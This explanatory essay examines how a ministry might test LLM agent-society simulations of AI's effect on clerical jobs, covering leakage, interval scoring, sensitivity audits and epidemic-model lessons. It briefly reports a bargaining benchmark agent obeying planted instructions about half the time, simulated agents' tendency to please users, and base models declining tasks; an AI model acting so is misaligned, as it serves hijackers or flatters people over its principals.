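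Aaru, the start-up that surveys simulated populations, took one day to repeat a complex survey for the consultancy EY, and Huxiu reports that the results closely matched the original. To judge that match, the ministry would need to know whether the base model's training data could have included the original results.

When a simulation and a survey disagree, it may be unclear which is right. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether anyone should trust the online survey panel either, and distinguishes measuring public opinion, which nobody can observe directly, from predicting something that officials will eventually count. The objection has some force for a question like "Would you retrain?", because a clerk's answer is only a rough guide to what the clerk will do. It is much weaker for clerical employment, which a statistical office counts.

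A compromise is to use the simulation alongside real respondents. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* treats simulated answers as too unreliable to stand in for people, and concentrates on other ways of using them. One simple method works as follows:

1. The ministry asks 400 real clerks whether they would retrain, and 41% say yes.
2. It asks the digital twins of the same 400, and 60% say yes, so the twins are 19 points too high.
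3. It asks a large simulated population, and 62% say yes.
4. It subtracts the 19 points and reports 43%.

The benefit of combining the simulation with the interviews depends on how closely each twin's answers correlate with those of its own clerk. If that correlation is r, the best combination gives as much information as at most n / (1 − r²) interviews, where n is the number actually done. With 400 interviews and a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 400 / 0.96, or about 417, so the whole simulated population would add no more information than about 17 extra interviews. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit would be about 1,111, and the simulation would be well worth having.

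### Treatment effects

Simulations may predict the effect of a change more accurately than they predict behaviour with or without it. Experimenters measure an effect by dividing people into groups at random, treating the groups differently and comparing them. If a simulation overstates managers' willingness to automate by 20 points both with and without a new rule, the error disappears when a ministry subtracts one figure from the other.

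The best evidence in defence of these simulations comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026). For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, they collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants, all on nationally representative American samples. They asked GPT-4 to respond to each version of the materials as a representative sample of Americans would, and calculated 469 effects from its answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used a slightly different set of experiments and reported a correlation of 0.85.

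The model also systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation does not detect this fault, because predictions that are always double the true values correlate perfectly with them. The ministry could use a simulation of this quality to judge whether one version of the rule works better than another, but the 2 points of employment that the rule appears to save might really be 1 point or less.

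The researchers then repeated the test on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Choosing between a dozen similar versions of a rule is more like this harder test than the original one on 70 experiments.

Survey experiments mostly record what people say after reading something, so trials of real programmes are a more demanding test. Recht reports that Eva Vivalt found language models surprisingly accurate at predicting the results of trials that economists had registered in advance and published in 2026. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens in December 2026, will pay prizes for forecasting trial results using only the analysis plans. The organisers warn that models trained on published research pick up its bias towards striking results,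 which may explain some of the overestimation.

In 2025, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues used the early work on experiments to argue that language-model simulations are a promising research method. They acknowledged problems such as bias, too little variety and a tendency to please the user, and recommended the method for pilot studies and exploration. Michael Bernstein, one of the co-authors, is a founder of Simile, the company that grew out of Smallville. Simile's supporters can also point to the 1,052 twins. Of five published experiments, the twins reproduced the same four that the real participants did. But five experiments are few, and the base model's training data may have included descriptions of all of them.

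*Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes rules that Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, has drawn up for political parties that want to replace focus groups with simulated voters. Under these rules, parties should not use simulated voters to learn how people make sense of an issue. They may use them to decide what to do if the decision is minor and the simulated voters are realistic enough for it. This allows their use in internal brainstorming, but not in deciding whether to join an alliance. By the same reasoning, the ministry could let simulated managers choose between two drafts of a guidance leaflet that it will test on real managers anyway, but it should not let them choose whether the rule becomes law.

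### Interaction between agents

The simulated people could not affect one another in any of these studies, although modelling such interaction is the main reason for building an agent society. A simulated population can match every survey and still behave unrealistically once its members interact.

Small differences in individual behaviour can produce very different outcomes for a group, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with the example of a riot. The same arithmetic applies to firms. Suppose there are 100, and each will replace its clerks with AI once enough other firms have done so. The first firm needs no example, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first firm automates, which persuades the second, and eventually all 100 have done it. Now suppose the second firm needs two examples instead of one. The first firm automates and no others follow.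 The average number of examples needed has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, a change no survey of employers could detect, but the number of firms that automate has fallen from 100 to 1.

A lack of variety among simulated people is a more serious fault in an agent society than in a poll, because a cascade depends on the few individuals who act early, and base models reproduce typical behaviour better than unusual behaviour. Taillandier and colleagues also report that agents do well when all of them know everything but struggle when some have private information. This weakness matters because a manager who is planning dismissals usually keeps the plan private.

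There is little evidence on whether simulated agents interact as real people do, partly because there is often no real community to compare them with. Huxiu describes an experiment by the company Emergence AI in which five virtual worlds, each with ten agents, ran on different base models or a mixture of them. Some worlds fell into disorder or collapsed for lack of cooperation, while others developed fairly stable government. Without a comparable real community, nobody can tell which base model produced the most realistic behaviour.

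The ministry could create its own comparison by having 60 managers and clerks play a hiring game in groups of ten, over several rounds, with small cash prizes. The contractor would run the same game with agents and compare both the average result and the spread across groups. If the simulation did not match the human results, the ministry would have no good reason to trust its account of how clerks compete for vacancies. A match would not prove much about the country, because a game is much simpler than a labour market.

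### When the base model already knows the answer

Comparing the ministry's simulation of the past decade with employment records may not be a reliable test, although this method worked for older models with written rules. The simulation uses a base model with training data up to autumn 2026, which includes newspapers, reports and perhaps the employment records themselves. If the simulated decade looks right, the agents may be reproducing that data, a problem researchers call training-data leakage.

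In 2025 Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that language models could recall the exact values of some major economic indicators, but not others, from before their training data ended. Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date did not stop it from using later information. Hiding names and dates also failed, because the models worked them out from small clues.

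The contractor can look for leakage in several ways:

- It can ask the base model directly for the result, with no personas and no simulation. If the model knows the figure, the test is worthless. If it doesn't, the test may still be contaminated, because a model can use knowledge that it does not produce on request.
- It can change the history. Suppose the prompts describe a country that postponed online tax forms by five years. If simulated tax offices still cut their staff in the year when the real ones did, the agents are drawing on memory.
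- It can compare accuracy before and after the training data ends. A simulation that does well up to autumn 2026 and much worse from then on was probably remembering.

The cleanest test uses only events from after the model's training data ends, with web access switched off. Ashokkumar and colleagues repeated their analysis for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation stayed high, which makes memory an unlikely explanation. If the ministry's contractor finishes its runs in May 2027, only one or two quarters of employment figures will be new to the base model. An open-weight model with training data ending in 2024 could be tested on more than two years of figures, but the ministry would learn less about the model it is using.

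The modellers also know the past, so a simulation can match it and still be wrong about the future. Climate modellers test their programs by hindcasting, which means running them over the past century with the known greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions and comparing the results with observed temperatures. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models could reproduce the warming of the twentieth century while disagreeing widely about how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases. The more sensitive models assumed less overall warming influence from human activity, largely because they assumed stronger cooling from air pollution, and the two differences cancelled out. A match with the past therefore could not show which model was right about the future. Forecasts published before the outcome was known are better evidence. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections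 published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 agreed with the warming that followed, or 14 after correcting for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences.

The ministry's contractor could tune its simulation by rewording personas until the simulated 2010s look right. To limit this, the ministry can withhold some regions or years of its unpublished records until the contractor has frozen the prompts.

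### Forecasting real events

Few simulations have been properly tested on future events, and most of those tests have involved elections. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated voters missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, while averages of ordinary polls from the same day missed by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

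Aaru's forecast of the 2024 presidential election was wrong, which Huxiu cites as evidence that reproducing the past is different from predicting the future. But one close election is a weak basis for judging the method. Ordinary polls also showed a close race, and a forecaster who gives the eventual loser a 55% chance has made only a small error. To judge Aaru, a commissioner would need its probabilities for many elections, including the ones it does not advertise.

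The Covid-19 pandemic provides a much better record, because the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published dated forecasts with uncertainty intervals for every American state. It released its model on 26 March 2020. At first the model assumed that daily deaths would follow a symmetrical bell-shaped curve, and did not simulate infections. The IHME fitted the curve to the deaths each state had reported so far, and used the experience of places such as Wuhan to estimate when deaths would peak.

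IHME's first forecast was about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. By 8 April the estimate had dropped to about 60,000, a figure the White House took up. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April. On 4 May IHME added a component that simulated transmission, and its forecast for early August rose to about 134,000, nearly double the figure from a week earlier. The actual total by early August was more than 150,000.

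The IHME model's main fault was its symmetrical curve, which required deaths to fall as fast as they had risen. In most states they fell more slowly, which data from the rise could not reveal. Critics of SAGE's Omicron scenarios later recommended simple methods that extend existing patterns, but the IHME model shows that such methods also fail when the pattern changes.

Roman Marchant and colleagues checked how often actual deaths fell outside the 95% intervals of IHME's model, which should happen about one time in twenty. In the first version, the next day's deaths in a state fell outside the interval as much as 70% of the time. Later versions missed less often, but Marchant and colleagues attributed this to wider intervals, since the central forecasts had not become more accurate. Eventually the intervals were so wide that the researchers doubted whether officials could use them for planning.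 IHME deserves credit for publishing forecasts that other people could score, which was not possible with SPI-M-O's scenarios.

### Scoring an interval

Marchant and colleagues found two opposite faults, intervals that were too narrow and intervals that were too wide. The interval score penalises both:

> score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here α is the chance that the outcome will fall outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10. If the outcome falls inside the interval, the distance is zero and the score is the interval's width. Lower scores are better. On average, forecasters score best by reporting what they really believe, without exaggerating or hiding doubt. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many American teams, used a weighted version of this score.

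Suppose the ministry's contractor forecasts, with 80% probability, that clerical employment will fall by between 3.7% and 6.3% over two years. A statistician at the ministry prepares a simple baseline from past two-year changes in clerical employment, and gets an interval from a 9% fall to a 3% rise. Employment actually falls by 1%.

| Forecast | Width | Distance missed | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
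| Agent society | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 + 10 × 2.7 | 29.6 |
| Simple baseline | 12 | 0 | 12 + 10 × 0 | 12 |

The baseline wins easily, although an official would have found it almost useless for planning. If employment had fallen by 5%, the agent society would have scored 2.6 and won by a wide margin. It would have beaten the baseline on any outcome between about −7.2% and −2.8%, because it could miss by up to 0.94 points and still score better. It would be fairer to compare average scores over separate forecasts for each region and quarter.

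The ministry should compare the simulation's forecast with past trends and with an interval from a good AI forecasting system that runs no simulation. Such systems have improved quickly, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters still finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the gap of 0.26 points per question was well within chance. If a single request to a forecasting system scores as well as a simulation of 10,000 workers and 500 firms, the ministry does not need the agent society for its forecast, though it might still want one to explore how firms could evade the rule.

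### Effects that have no precedent

All these tests rely on events that have happened or soon will. The ministry wants to know what employers will do when AI can do 55% of a clerk's work, and no employer has faced that situation yet. A simulation could pass every test based on 2027 and still be completely wrong about 2029, and the ministry would find out only afterwards.

Climate modellers also make projections for conditions nobody has experienced, but the physics of greenhouse gases will be the same in 2100. There is no comparable law for how managers behave, and they may change their habits as AI improves. No test can remove this difficulty, so the ministry has to decide how much to rely on the available substitutes.

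One substitute is data from early adopters. Some firms already let AI influence staffing decisions, and some of those voluntarily require a person to review each decision. The ministry could check whether its simulation reproduces the differences between firms that require review and firms that don't. But firms that choose to require review may treat their staff better anyway. Data on early effects can also conflict. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In the same year Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found no effect on pay or hours larger than 1%. A contractor could make a simulation look valid by choosing whichever study it matches. The ministry should therefore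 choose the data itself, preferably from its own country.

Another test is to make short-term forecasts repeatedly, for example of clerical employment every quarter, which would give the contractor a record within a year or two. This is the hardest evidence to fake, and it would expose a bad simulation early. It is weaker evidence that a simulation is good, because it could be accurate for a few quarters while AI changes little and still be badly wrong when AI changes a lot. Quarterly totals also do not test the effect of the rule. For that, the ministry needs a conditional forecast, and Alexander lists conditional questions among those on which AI forecasters have yet to prove themselves.

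Older technologies offer complete histories to test against. In the decades after 1920, American telephone companies replaced human operators with mechanical switches. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that younger women who entered the labour market afterwards found other work, but that existing operators were less likely to have a job ten years on. The economist James Bessen has described how cash machines reduced the number of tellers that each American bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, so the total number of tellers did not fall for many years. A simulation of office work should be able to produce both kinds of adjustment. The drawback of such cases is leakage, because a base model's training data probably includes many accounts of cash machines. The telephone case is more useful, because many cities changed over at different dates and the contractor can test whether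 the simulation gets the differences between little-known cities right.

These technologies are also limited guides to the effects of AI. Younger women who could no longer become telephone operators found secretarial and other jobs that the new switches could not do. AI may be able to do much of the work that people would turn to in place of clerical jobs, and a simulation tuned to the telephone case would probably underestimate this effect.

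These substitute tests are therefore better for rejecting a simulation than for approving one. If the simulation can't reproduce the operators' experience or beat a simple trend over four quarters, the ministry should not use it for policy. If it passes, the ministry still has to say how far its forecasts go beyond the tested range. If AI does 15% of clerical work in the firms that supplied the test data, results for levels near 15% have some support, but results for 55% depend on the assumption that managers will keep behaving the same way. The ministry should print the tested level beside each figure and publish results for much higher levels as scenarios. As more firms adopt AI, the contractor can repeat the tests with new employment statistics and raise the tested level.

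## Measuring how uncertain one simulation is

In the scoring example, the contractor forecast that clerical employment would fall by between 3.7% and 6.3%, and the real figure was well outside that interval. A contractor can arrive at such a narrow interval honestly by running the simulation 20 times with different seeds, finding that the results cluster around a fall of 5%, and reporting their spread. But the result also depends on the base model, the layout of the personas and the value of every input, and other reasonable choices for these might have changed it much more than a new seed does.

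To find out, the contractor has to vary those choices too. Researchers did this for CovidSim, the pandemic model behind Report 9, but only after the government had acted on the report.

### CovidSim's 940 inputs

In February 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a study of how uncertainty about CovidSim's inputs affected the number of deaths it predicted. Edeling's employer, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science (CWI, 2021), said the reason for the study was that experimenters routinely put error bars on their measurements, but modellers often publish predictions without them.

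CovidSim has 940 inputs. Many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in simulating Covid-19 at the time. With advice from Ferguson's group, Edeling's team picked 60 to examine. After three exploratory rounds, the team kept the 19 that mattered most and gave each a range based on data or expert judgement. It treated every value within a range as equally likely.

Even with only 19 inputs, testing every combination of three values for each would take 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.2 billion. The team instead used a method that starts from one central combination, checks which inputs change the result most, and concentrates the remaining runs on those. This took 3,000 runs on a supercomputer for each of two scenarios.

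Both scenarios assumed social distancing, isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households, and closure of schools and universities. In the stricter scenario, distancing and closures began when weekly intensive care cases rose above 60 and stopped when they fell below 15. In the looser scenario, the thresholds were 400 and 300.

Report 9 gave a total of 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs led to totals five or six times as high. Report 9's figure was near the bottom of the range that contained the middle 68% of results. This uncertainty matters for planning. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the same program reached that total in less than 200 days.

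### Which inputs cause the spread

Edeling's team also calculated how much of the spread came from each input. It used variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent sources add up. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the total variance that the input causes on its own:

> Sobol index of an input = variance of the average result at each value of that input / variance of all results

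An invented example from the ministry has two uncertain inputs, the share of clerical work that AI can do and the share of firms that comply with the rule. Each has two equally likely values. The table gives the simulated change in clerical employment.

| | Few firms comply | Most firms comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 40% of clerical work | −3% | −1% |
| AI does 55% of clerical work | −11% | −5% |

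The average of the four results is −5 and their variance is 14. Someone who knew only what AI could do would expect −2 or −8, and those two averages have a variance of 9. The index for AI capability is therefore 9/14, or 64%. Someone who knew only the level of compliance would expect −7 or −3, which have a variance of 4, so the index for compliance is 29%. The remaining 7% comes from the two inputs acting together, because compliance makes more difference when AI can do more. With these numbers, the ministry would learn more from a better estimate of AI capability than from a survey of compliance.

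Three of CovidSim's 19 inputs explained about 50% of the variance in the stricter scenario and 67% in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The time to becoming infectious mattered most only in the early weeks. CWI notes that the other two depend on human behaviour and that government policy can influence them. The separate effects of all 19 inputs added up to a little under 80% of the variance in the stricter scenario and about 90% in the looser one, and combinations of inputs caused the rest.

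Sobol indices depend on the ranges the researchers choose for the inputs. If the ministry's contractor assumed that AI could do between 50% and 55% of clerical work, the index for capability would shrink, although nobody would have learned anything about AI. A reviewer should therefore check the ranges against the register before looking at the indices.

Edeling's team also measured how much the program magnified doubt about its inputs. It divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its average, which gives a percentage that can be compared across inputs measured in days and results measured in deaths:

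> amplification = average (standard deviation / mean) of the results ÷ average (standard deviation / mean) of the inputs

The inputs varied by 19.5% on average. In the stricter scenario the death counts varied by 61%, so the program amplified the uncertainty about threefold. In the looser scenario they varied by 39%, or about twofold amplification. The amplification was greater in the stricter scenario, even though it had fewer deaths, because a few combinations of inputs still led to very large epidemics.

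### When the real figure falls outside the range

Even the wider ranges did not cover Britain's recorded deaths well. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, which suggests that the virus had been spreading for longer than Report 9 assumed. Estimating the intensive care thresholds from real data did not solve the problem.

Edeling's team did not treat this as a failed forecast by Ferguson's group. Report 9 had not claimed to match the deaths of the following months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. The team concluded that varying the inputs covers parameter uncertainty, but that the real outcome can still fall outside the range if the program lacks an important process or the scenario is wrong.

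Ferguson told the Covid-19 Inquiry that modellers can attach probabilities to their inputs or show how the output changes with each one, but that these methods present uncertainty without reducing it. Most epidemic models, including the Omicron models, do not predict how people will change their behaviour of their own accord. An agent society might improve on this, since its agents can react to events. But their reactions depend on the text they receive, which adds a kind of uncertainty that CovidSim did not have.

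### Rewriting a persona

The experiment behind Ferrara's 76-point figure used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two agents played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated every version with 30 seeds.

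The researchers gave each agent a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term score, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, and adjust its strategy. They wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. Switching from the paragraph to the list caused the 76-point drop in cooperation when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both sides. The same switch lowered cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

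*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study by the same group, reports that cooperation in GPT-5.2 fell from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the list. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 62 to 88 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. DeepSeek was less stable than it had first appeared, because the table format lowered its cooperation by about 8 points. A team that had tried only the list would have missed that drop.

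The three versions are not quite equivalent. The list puts being competitive on its own line, while the paragraph mentions it in passing at the end, so a careful human reader might also find the list slightly more aggressive. The program also counts any reply it cannot parse as a defection. Still, few people would expect such a small difference in emphasis to turn near-total cooperation into near-total conflict, or think to record it.

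Ye and colleagues checked whether a contractor could catch such problems cheaply by testing one agent at a time. To do this, they also had a single agent play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The table shows how many points the rate of cooperation moved when the persona was rewritten from a paragraph to a list.

| Base model | One agent against fixed strategies | Two agents against each other |
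|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 |

Interaction between agents made the effect much larger in three models and almost removed it in the fourth. The pattern also depended on the persona's format. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a table shifted cooperation by 59 points against the fixed strategies but by only 1 point when two agents played each other. The ministry would therefore learn little about how stable the whole population is by testing simulated managers one by one.

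### A network of agents arguing about AI regulation

A game with two moves is far simpler than a labour market, so both studies also simulated a small social network. A hundred agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each had a fixed opinion on a five-point scale and saw recent posts from its neighbours. Over 15 rounds, active agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The studies measured how often agents responded to others who shared their opinion, which is a sign of an echo chamber. Because the opinions never changed, the experiment gives no evidence about how people might be persuaded for or against regulation.

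Ferrara reports that the starting network clearly affected how often agents interacted with like-minded agents. These interactions made up 46% of the total when agents had few links to others with similar opinions, and 54% when they had modestly more. The share also depended on which agents were best connected: it was 76% when they were supporters of regulation and 69% when they were opponents. This sensitivity is reasonable, since real networks differ in the same ways.

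The effect of the persona's format is harder to justify. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the personas from lists into prose, the GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but they often responded to different people, and the network became noticeably less divided by opinion. An official who checked only the number of posts and replies would have missed this change.

The two studies disagree about some settings. In the first, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber in GPT-5.2, while making agents active more often had no clear effect. In the second, the number of posts had no clear effect, but how often agents were active had a strong one. The researchers used different statistical tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. A ministry should not stop testing a setting just because one audit found that it made no difference.

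### What to vary

The group's list of things to vary has eight dimensions that concern the design of the simulation and five that concern its wording. The ministry's contractor could apply it like this:

| Kind | What to vary | Ministry example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Base model and its settings | Run the simulation on models from four companies |
| Design | Attributes of the agents | Include each clerk's savings, or leave them out |
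| Design | Beliefs and reasoning | Let managers revise their view of AI every month, or keep it fixed |
| Design | Memory | Give agents the last six months, or the last twelve |
| Design | Rules of interaction | Let clerks reply to managers, or only receive decisions |
| Design | The intervention | Apply the rule to all firms at once, or to large firms first |
| Design | Environment | Let clerks hear only from colleagues, or also from clerks elsewhere |
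| Design | Population | Simulate 500 firms, or 2,000 smaller ones |
| Wording | Format | Write personas as a paragraph, a list or a table |
| Wording | Order and position of instructions | Put the rule before the firm's accounts, or after them |
| Wording | Choice of words | "Dismiss" or "let go" |
| Wording | Presentation of the past | List every event, or summarise them |
| Wording | Order of exchanges | Let the manager open a conversation, or the clerk |

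Researchers record the results on what the group calls a Social Simulation Audit Card. They begin by writing down the claim and the part of it that has to survive, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a stated margin. For each variation, they decide whether it corresponds to a real difference in the world or only to a choice inside the program. They fix the alternatives, the base models, the number of runs and the pass mark before they see any results. Then they report how far the result moved and give one of four verdicts:

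| Verdict | Meaning | Ministry example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The claim passed every variation, and the tests were broad and precise enough | The rule saves jobs in every version |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the realistic conditions tested | The rule saves jobs only if most firms comply |
| Implementation-sensitive | Choices with no real-world counterpart change the conclusion | The rule saves jobs only if the personas are lists |
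| Inconclusive | There were too few tests, or the results were too noisy | Two of the four base models kept returning unreadable replies |

The group applied the card to its own experiments. A claim that GPT-5.2's agents cooperate reliably was implementation-sensitive. The claim that echo chambers form in the network received two verdicts. Ferrara called it scope-limited, because like-minded interactions made up more than half of the total only in some starting networks. Ye and colleagues called it inconclusive, because nobody had defined how much like-minded interaction counts as an echo chamber. The ministry can avoid this by setting its pass mark in the contract. For example, the contract could require the rule to save at least one percentage point of clerical employment with every base model and every persona format.

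The weakest part of the card is the decision about which variations are realistic. The group classed how often agents are active as a programming choice, though real people differ a great deal in how often they post. A contractor could deliberately do the reverse. If a result depended on a programming choice, the contractor could call that choice a real-world condition and so label the result "scope-limited", which sounds more respectable than "implementation-sensitive". Someone outside the contractor's team should make this classification.

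### Objections to audits

Ferrara answers the objection that every method, including surveys and laboratory experiments, is sensitive to the researcher's choices. That is true, but survey and laboratory researchers have routines for dealing with this sensitivity, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable specifications. Researchers who simulate people with language models have not yet agreed on a routine.

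A deeper objection is that agents are not people, so even a stable result is not evidence about people. But a result that survives many changes deserves more weight than one that does not, though less than evidence from human subjects. The ministry would still need to compare its agents with real managers, but an audit is worth doing first, because that comparison is pointless if the simulation's result changes with the layout of a persona.

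Testing three versions of all 13 dimensions in every combination is impractical because it would take 3¹³ settings, or about 1.6 million, before repeating any of them with new seeds. Changing one dimension at a time needs only 27 settings, but it would miss cases like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the effect of the format depended on the base model. Ferrara recommends concentrating on the dimensions most likely to affect the claim, trying several alternatives for each, and including models from several companies. The researchers should then list the dimensions they did not test.

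### The ministry's 240 runs

Suppose the contractor follows this advice and varies the base model and the persona format. It uses 4 base models, 3 formats and 20 seeds for each combination, which makes 240 runs. Each run needs 252,000 requests to a base model, so all 240 need about 60 million, four times as many as the contractor's original runs. The average result is a 5% fall in clerical employment over 24 months with the rule in force.

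The contractor then measures the spread from each source separately. To find the effect of the seeds, it compares runs that share a base model and a format. To find the effect of the formats, it compares the average result for each format, and it does the same for the base models.

| Source | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 16 |
| Persona format | 3 | 9 |
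| Seed | 1 | 1 |
| All three, if independent | √26 = 5.1 | 26 |

The total is 5.1 and not 8, because independent sources sometimes push in opposite directions and partly cancel out. If the results follow a bell curve, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. This gives two very different intervals:

> Seeds only: −5 ± 1.28 × 1, or −6.3 to −3.7
>
> All three sources: −5 ± 1.28 × 5.1, or −11.5 to 1.5

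The first interval scored 29.6 in the earlier example. The second, which includes the possibility that clerical employment rises, would have scored 13.1, slightly worse than the 12 for the statistician's simple baseline. On this evidence, the simulation would add nothing to a forecast based on past trends, and the ministry would have found that out before relying on it.

Running more seeds would hardly help, since seeds cause only 1 of the 26 points of variance. Adding base models and formats would give a better estimate of the other 25. Four base models are too few to measure the spread between models well. If results across models follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 4 measured on four models is compatible with a true value from about 2.3 to 14.9.

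The calculation also assumes that the format has the same effect in every base model, which was clearly untrue in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The contractor can check this assumption by comparing the 12 combinations of model and format. If the mismatch between them has a standard deviation of 3, the total standard deviation rises to 5.9 and the interval widens to between −12.6 and 2.6.

*Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts, similarly separates the difficulty of each question, the effect of wording and the variation between identical runs. A team that runs each wording only once cannot tell the last two apart and will attribute some random variation to the wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses 10 seeds and 30 wordings for each question, and records the spread as undefined instead of zero when a model refuses to answer.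 The ministry needs the same precaution, because if a base model declines to dismiss anyone and the program treats that as "no change", the result will look perfectly stable.

According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), OpenAI's developer interface has no seed setting for GPT-5.2, so researchers have to repeat the same request and measure the variation directly. With such models, the ministry's 20 seeds fix only the program's own random draws, such as which firm acts first, and the base model's replies still vary between runs that use the same seed.

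Results for small groups need more repeat runs than national totals do. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf, ran one model with three different seeds. The model's overall success rate was 30%, 30% and 29%. The rate at which it obeyed instructions planted by someone else, which was based on fewer cases, was 57%, 46% and 47%. A simulation's forecast for clerks over 55 in small towns would vary in the same way.

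### What the wider interval leaves out

The interval from −11.5 to 1.5 covers three sources of uncertainty, but the ministry knows of several others. The contractor used a single value for the share of clerical work that AI can do, though the register gives a range of 35% to 80% for 2029. It also used a single price for AI systems and a single level of compliance, and did not vary 11 of the 13 audit dimensions. All 240 runs share a structural fault, which is that firms cannot move offices abroad. The four base models may also share a bias in favour of AI.

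Some of these gaps are easy to fill. The contractor can draw new values for AI capability, compliance and price in each run, as Edeling's team did with CovidSim's inputs, and then calculate Sobol indices for the numerical inputs and the design choices together. The missing processes and the shared errors are harder to measure, and the best available guide to their size is the simulation's record of past forecasts. If its quarterly forecasts have missed by more than the interval allows, the interval is too narrow.

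Until there is such a record, the ministry should describe −11.5 to 1.5 as the range that contains about 80% of results across the base models, formats and seeds tested, and should not tell a minister that the real figure has an 80% chance of falling in that range.

### Cornell's decision to reopen

Even an interval that runs from a large fall to a small rise can help a decision-maker choose between options, because one option can be better across almost the whole range of uncertainty. Cornell University faced such a choice in the summer of 2020, when it had to decide whether to bring students back to its campus in Ithaca, New York.

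*Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (Frazier, Cashore and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built for the university that divided students and staff into groups and followed them through infection, testing, isolation and recovery. Nobody had measured the key inputs among college students, so the modellers set a plausible range for each and ran the model on 2,000 combinations spread evenly across the ranges. For several inputs, moving from one end of the range to the other changed the predicted number of infections by more than 500, compared with a baseline of about 250.

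The modellers asked how much testing the university would need to control the epidemic under nearly every plausible combination, rather than trying to produce one reliable number. They ranked the combinations from optimistic to pessimistic. With two tests a week for everyone, infections stayed below 1,000 in all but the most pessimistic cases. More frequent testing kept them low even in a case worse than 99% of the others. Cornell's leaders decided that if they reopened, they would test as often as they reliably could.

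The modellers also simulated Cornell teaching only online. Many students would then still return to flats they had already rented in Ithaca, and the university would find it hard to make them take tests. Frazier and colleagues drew 200 combinations of inputs and ran both options on each one. In almost every case there were fewer infections with the campus open. In the few cases where there were more, the difference was small because the virus was spreading slowly under both options. The ranking of the two options was therefore much less uncertain than the number of infections.

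When Cornell reopened, about 75% of its students returned. There were fewer than 250 infections that autumn, close to the model's central scenario. Frazier and colleagues call the close match accidental, since they had known that the inputs could be wrong. They think it matters more that the outcome fell within the range. Over the whole academic year there were fewer than 1,044 infections among students and staff, fewer than at many similar universities that taught only online.

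The result is stronger evidence for the decision than for the model. Nobody observed an online term at Cornell, and the people who evaluated the decision had also recommended it. When they later fitted the model to the actual infections, they estimated that an online term would have done as well only if more than 80% of the returning students had kept taking tests. Cornell also had advantages many universities lacked, including a veterinary college that could process tests in bulk, a location several hours from any large city, and students who mostly followed the rules.

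The modellers also had not realised that varsity athletes and members of fraternities and sororities spread the virus much more than other students, so their first testing plan was not the most efficient. In 2021 they planned weekly tests for vaccinated students, but infections with the Delta variant rose so quickly at the start of term that the university had to test some groups more often and hire more contact tracers. Daily cases then fell sharply.

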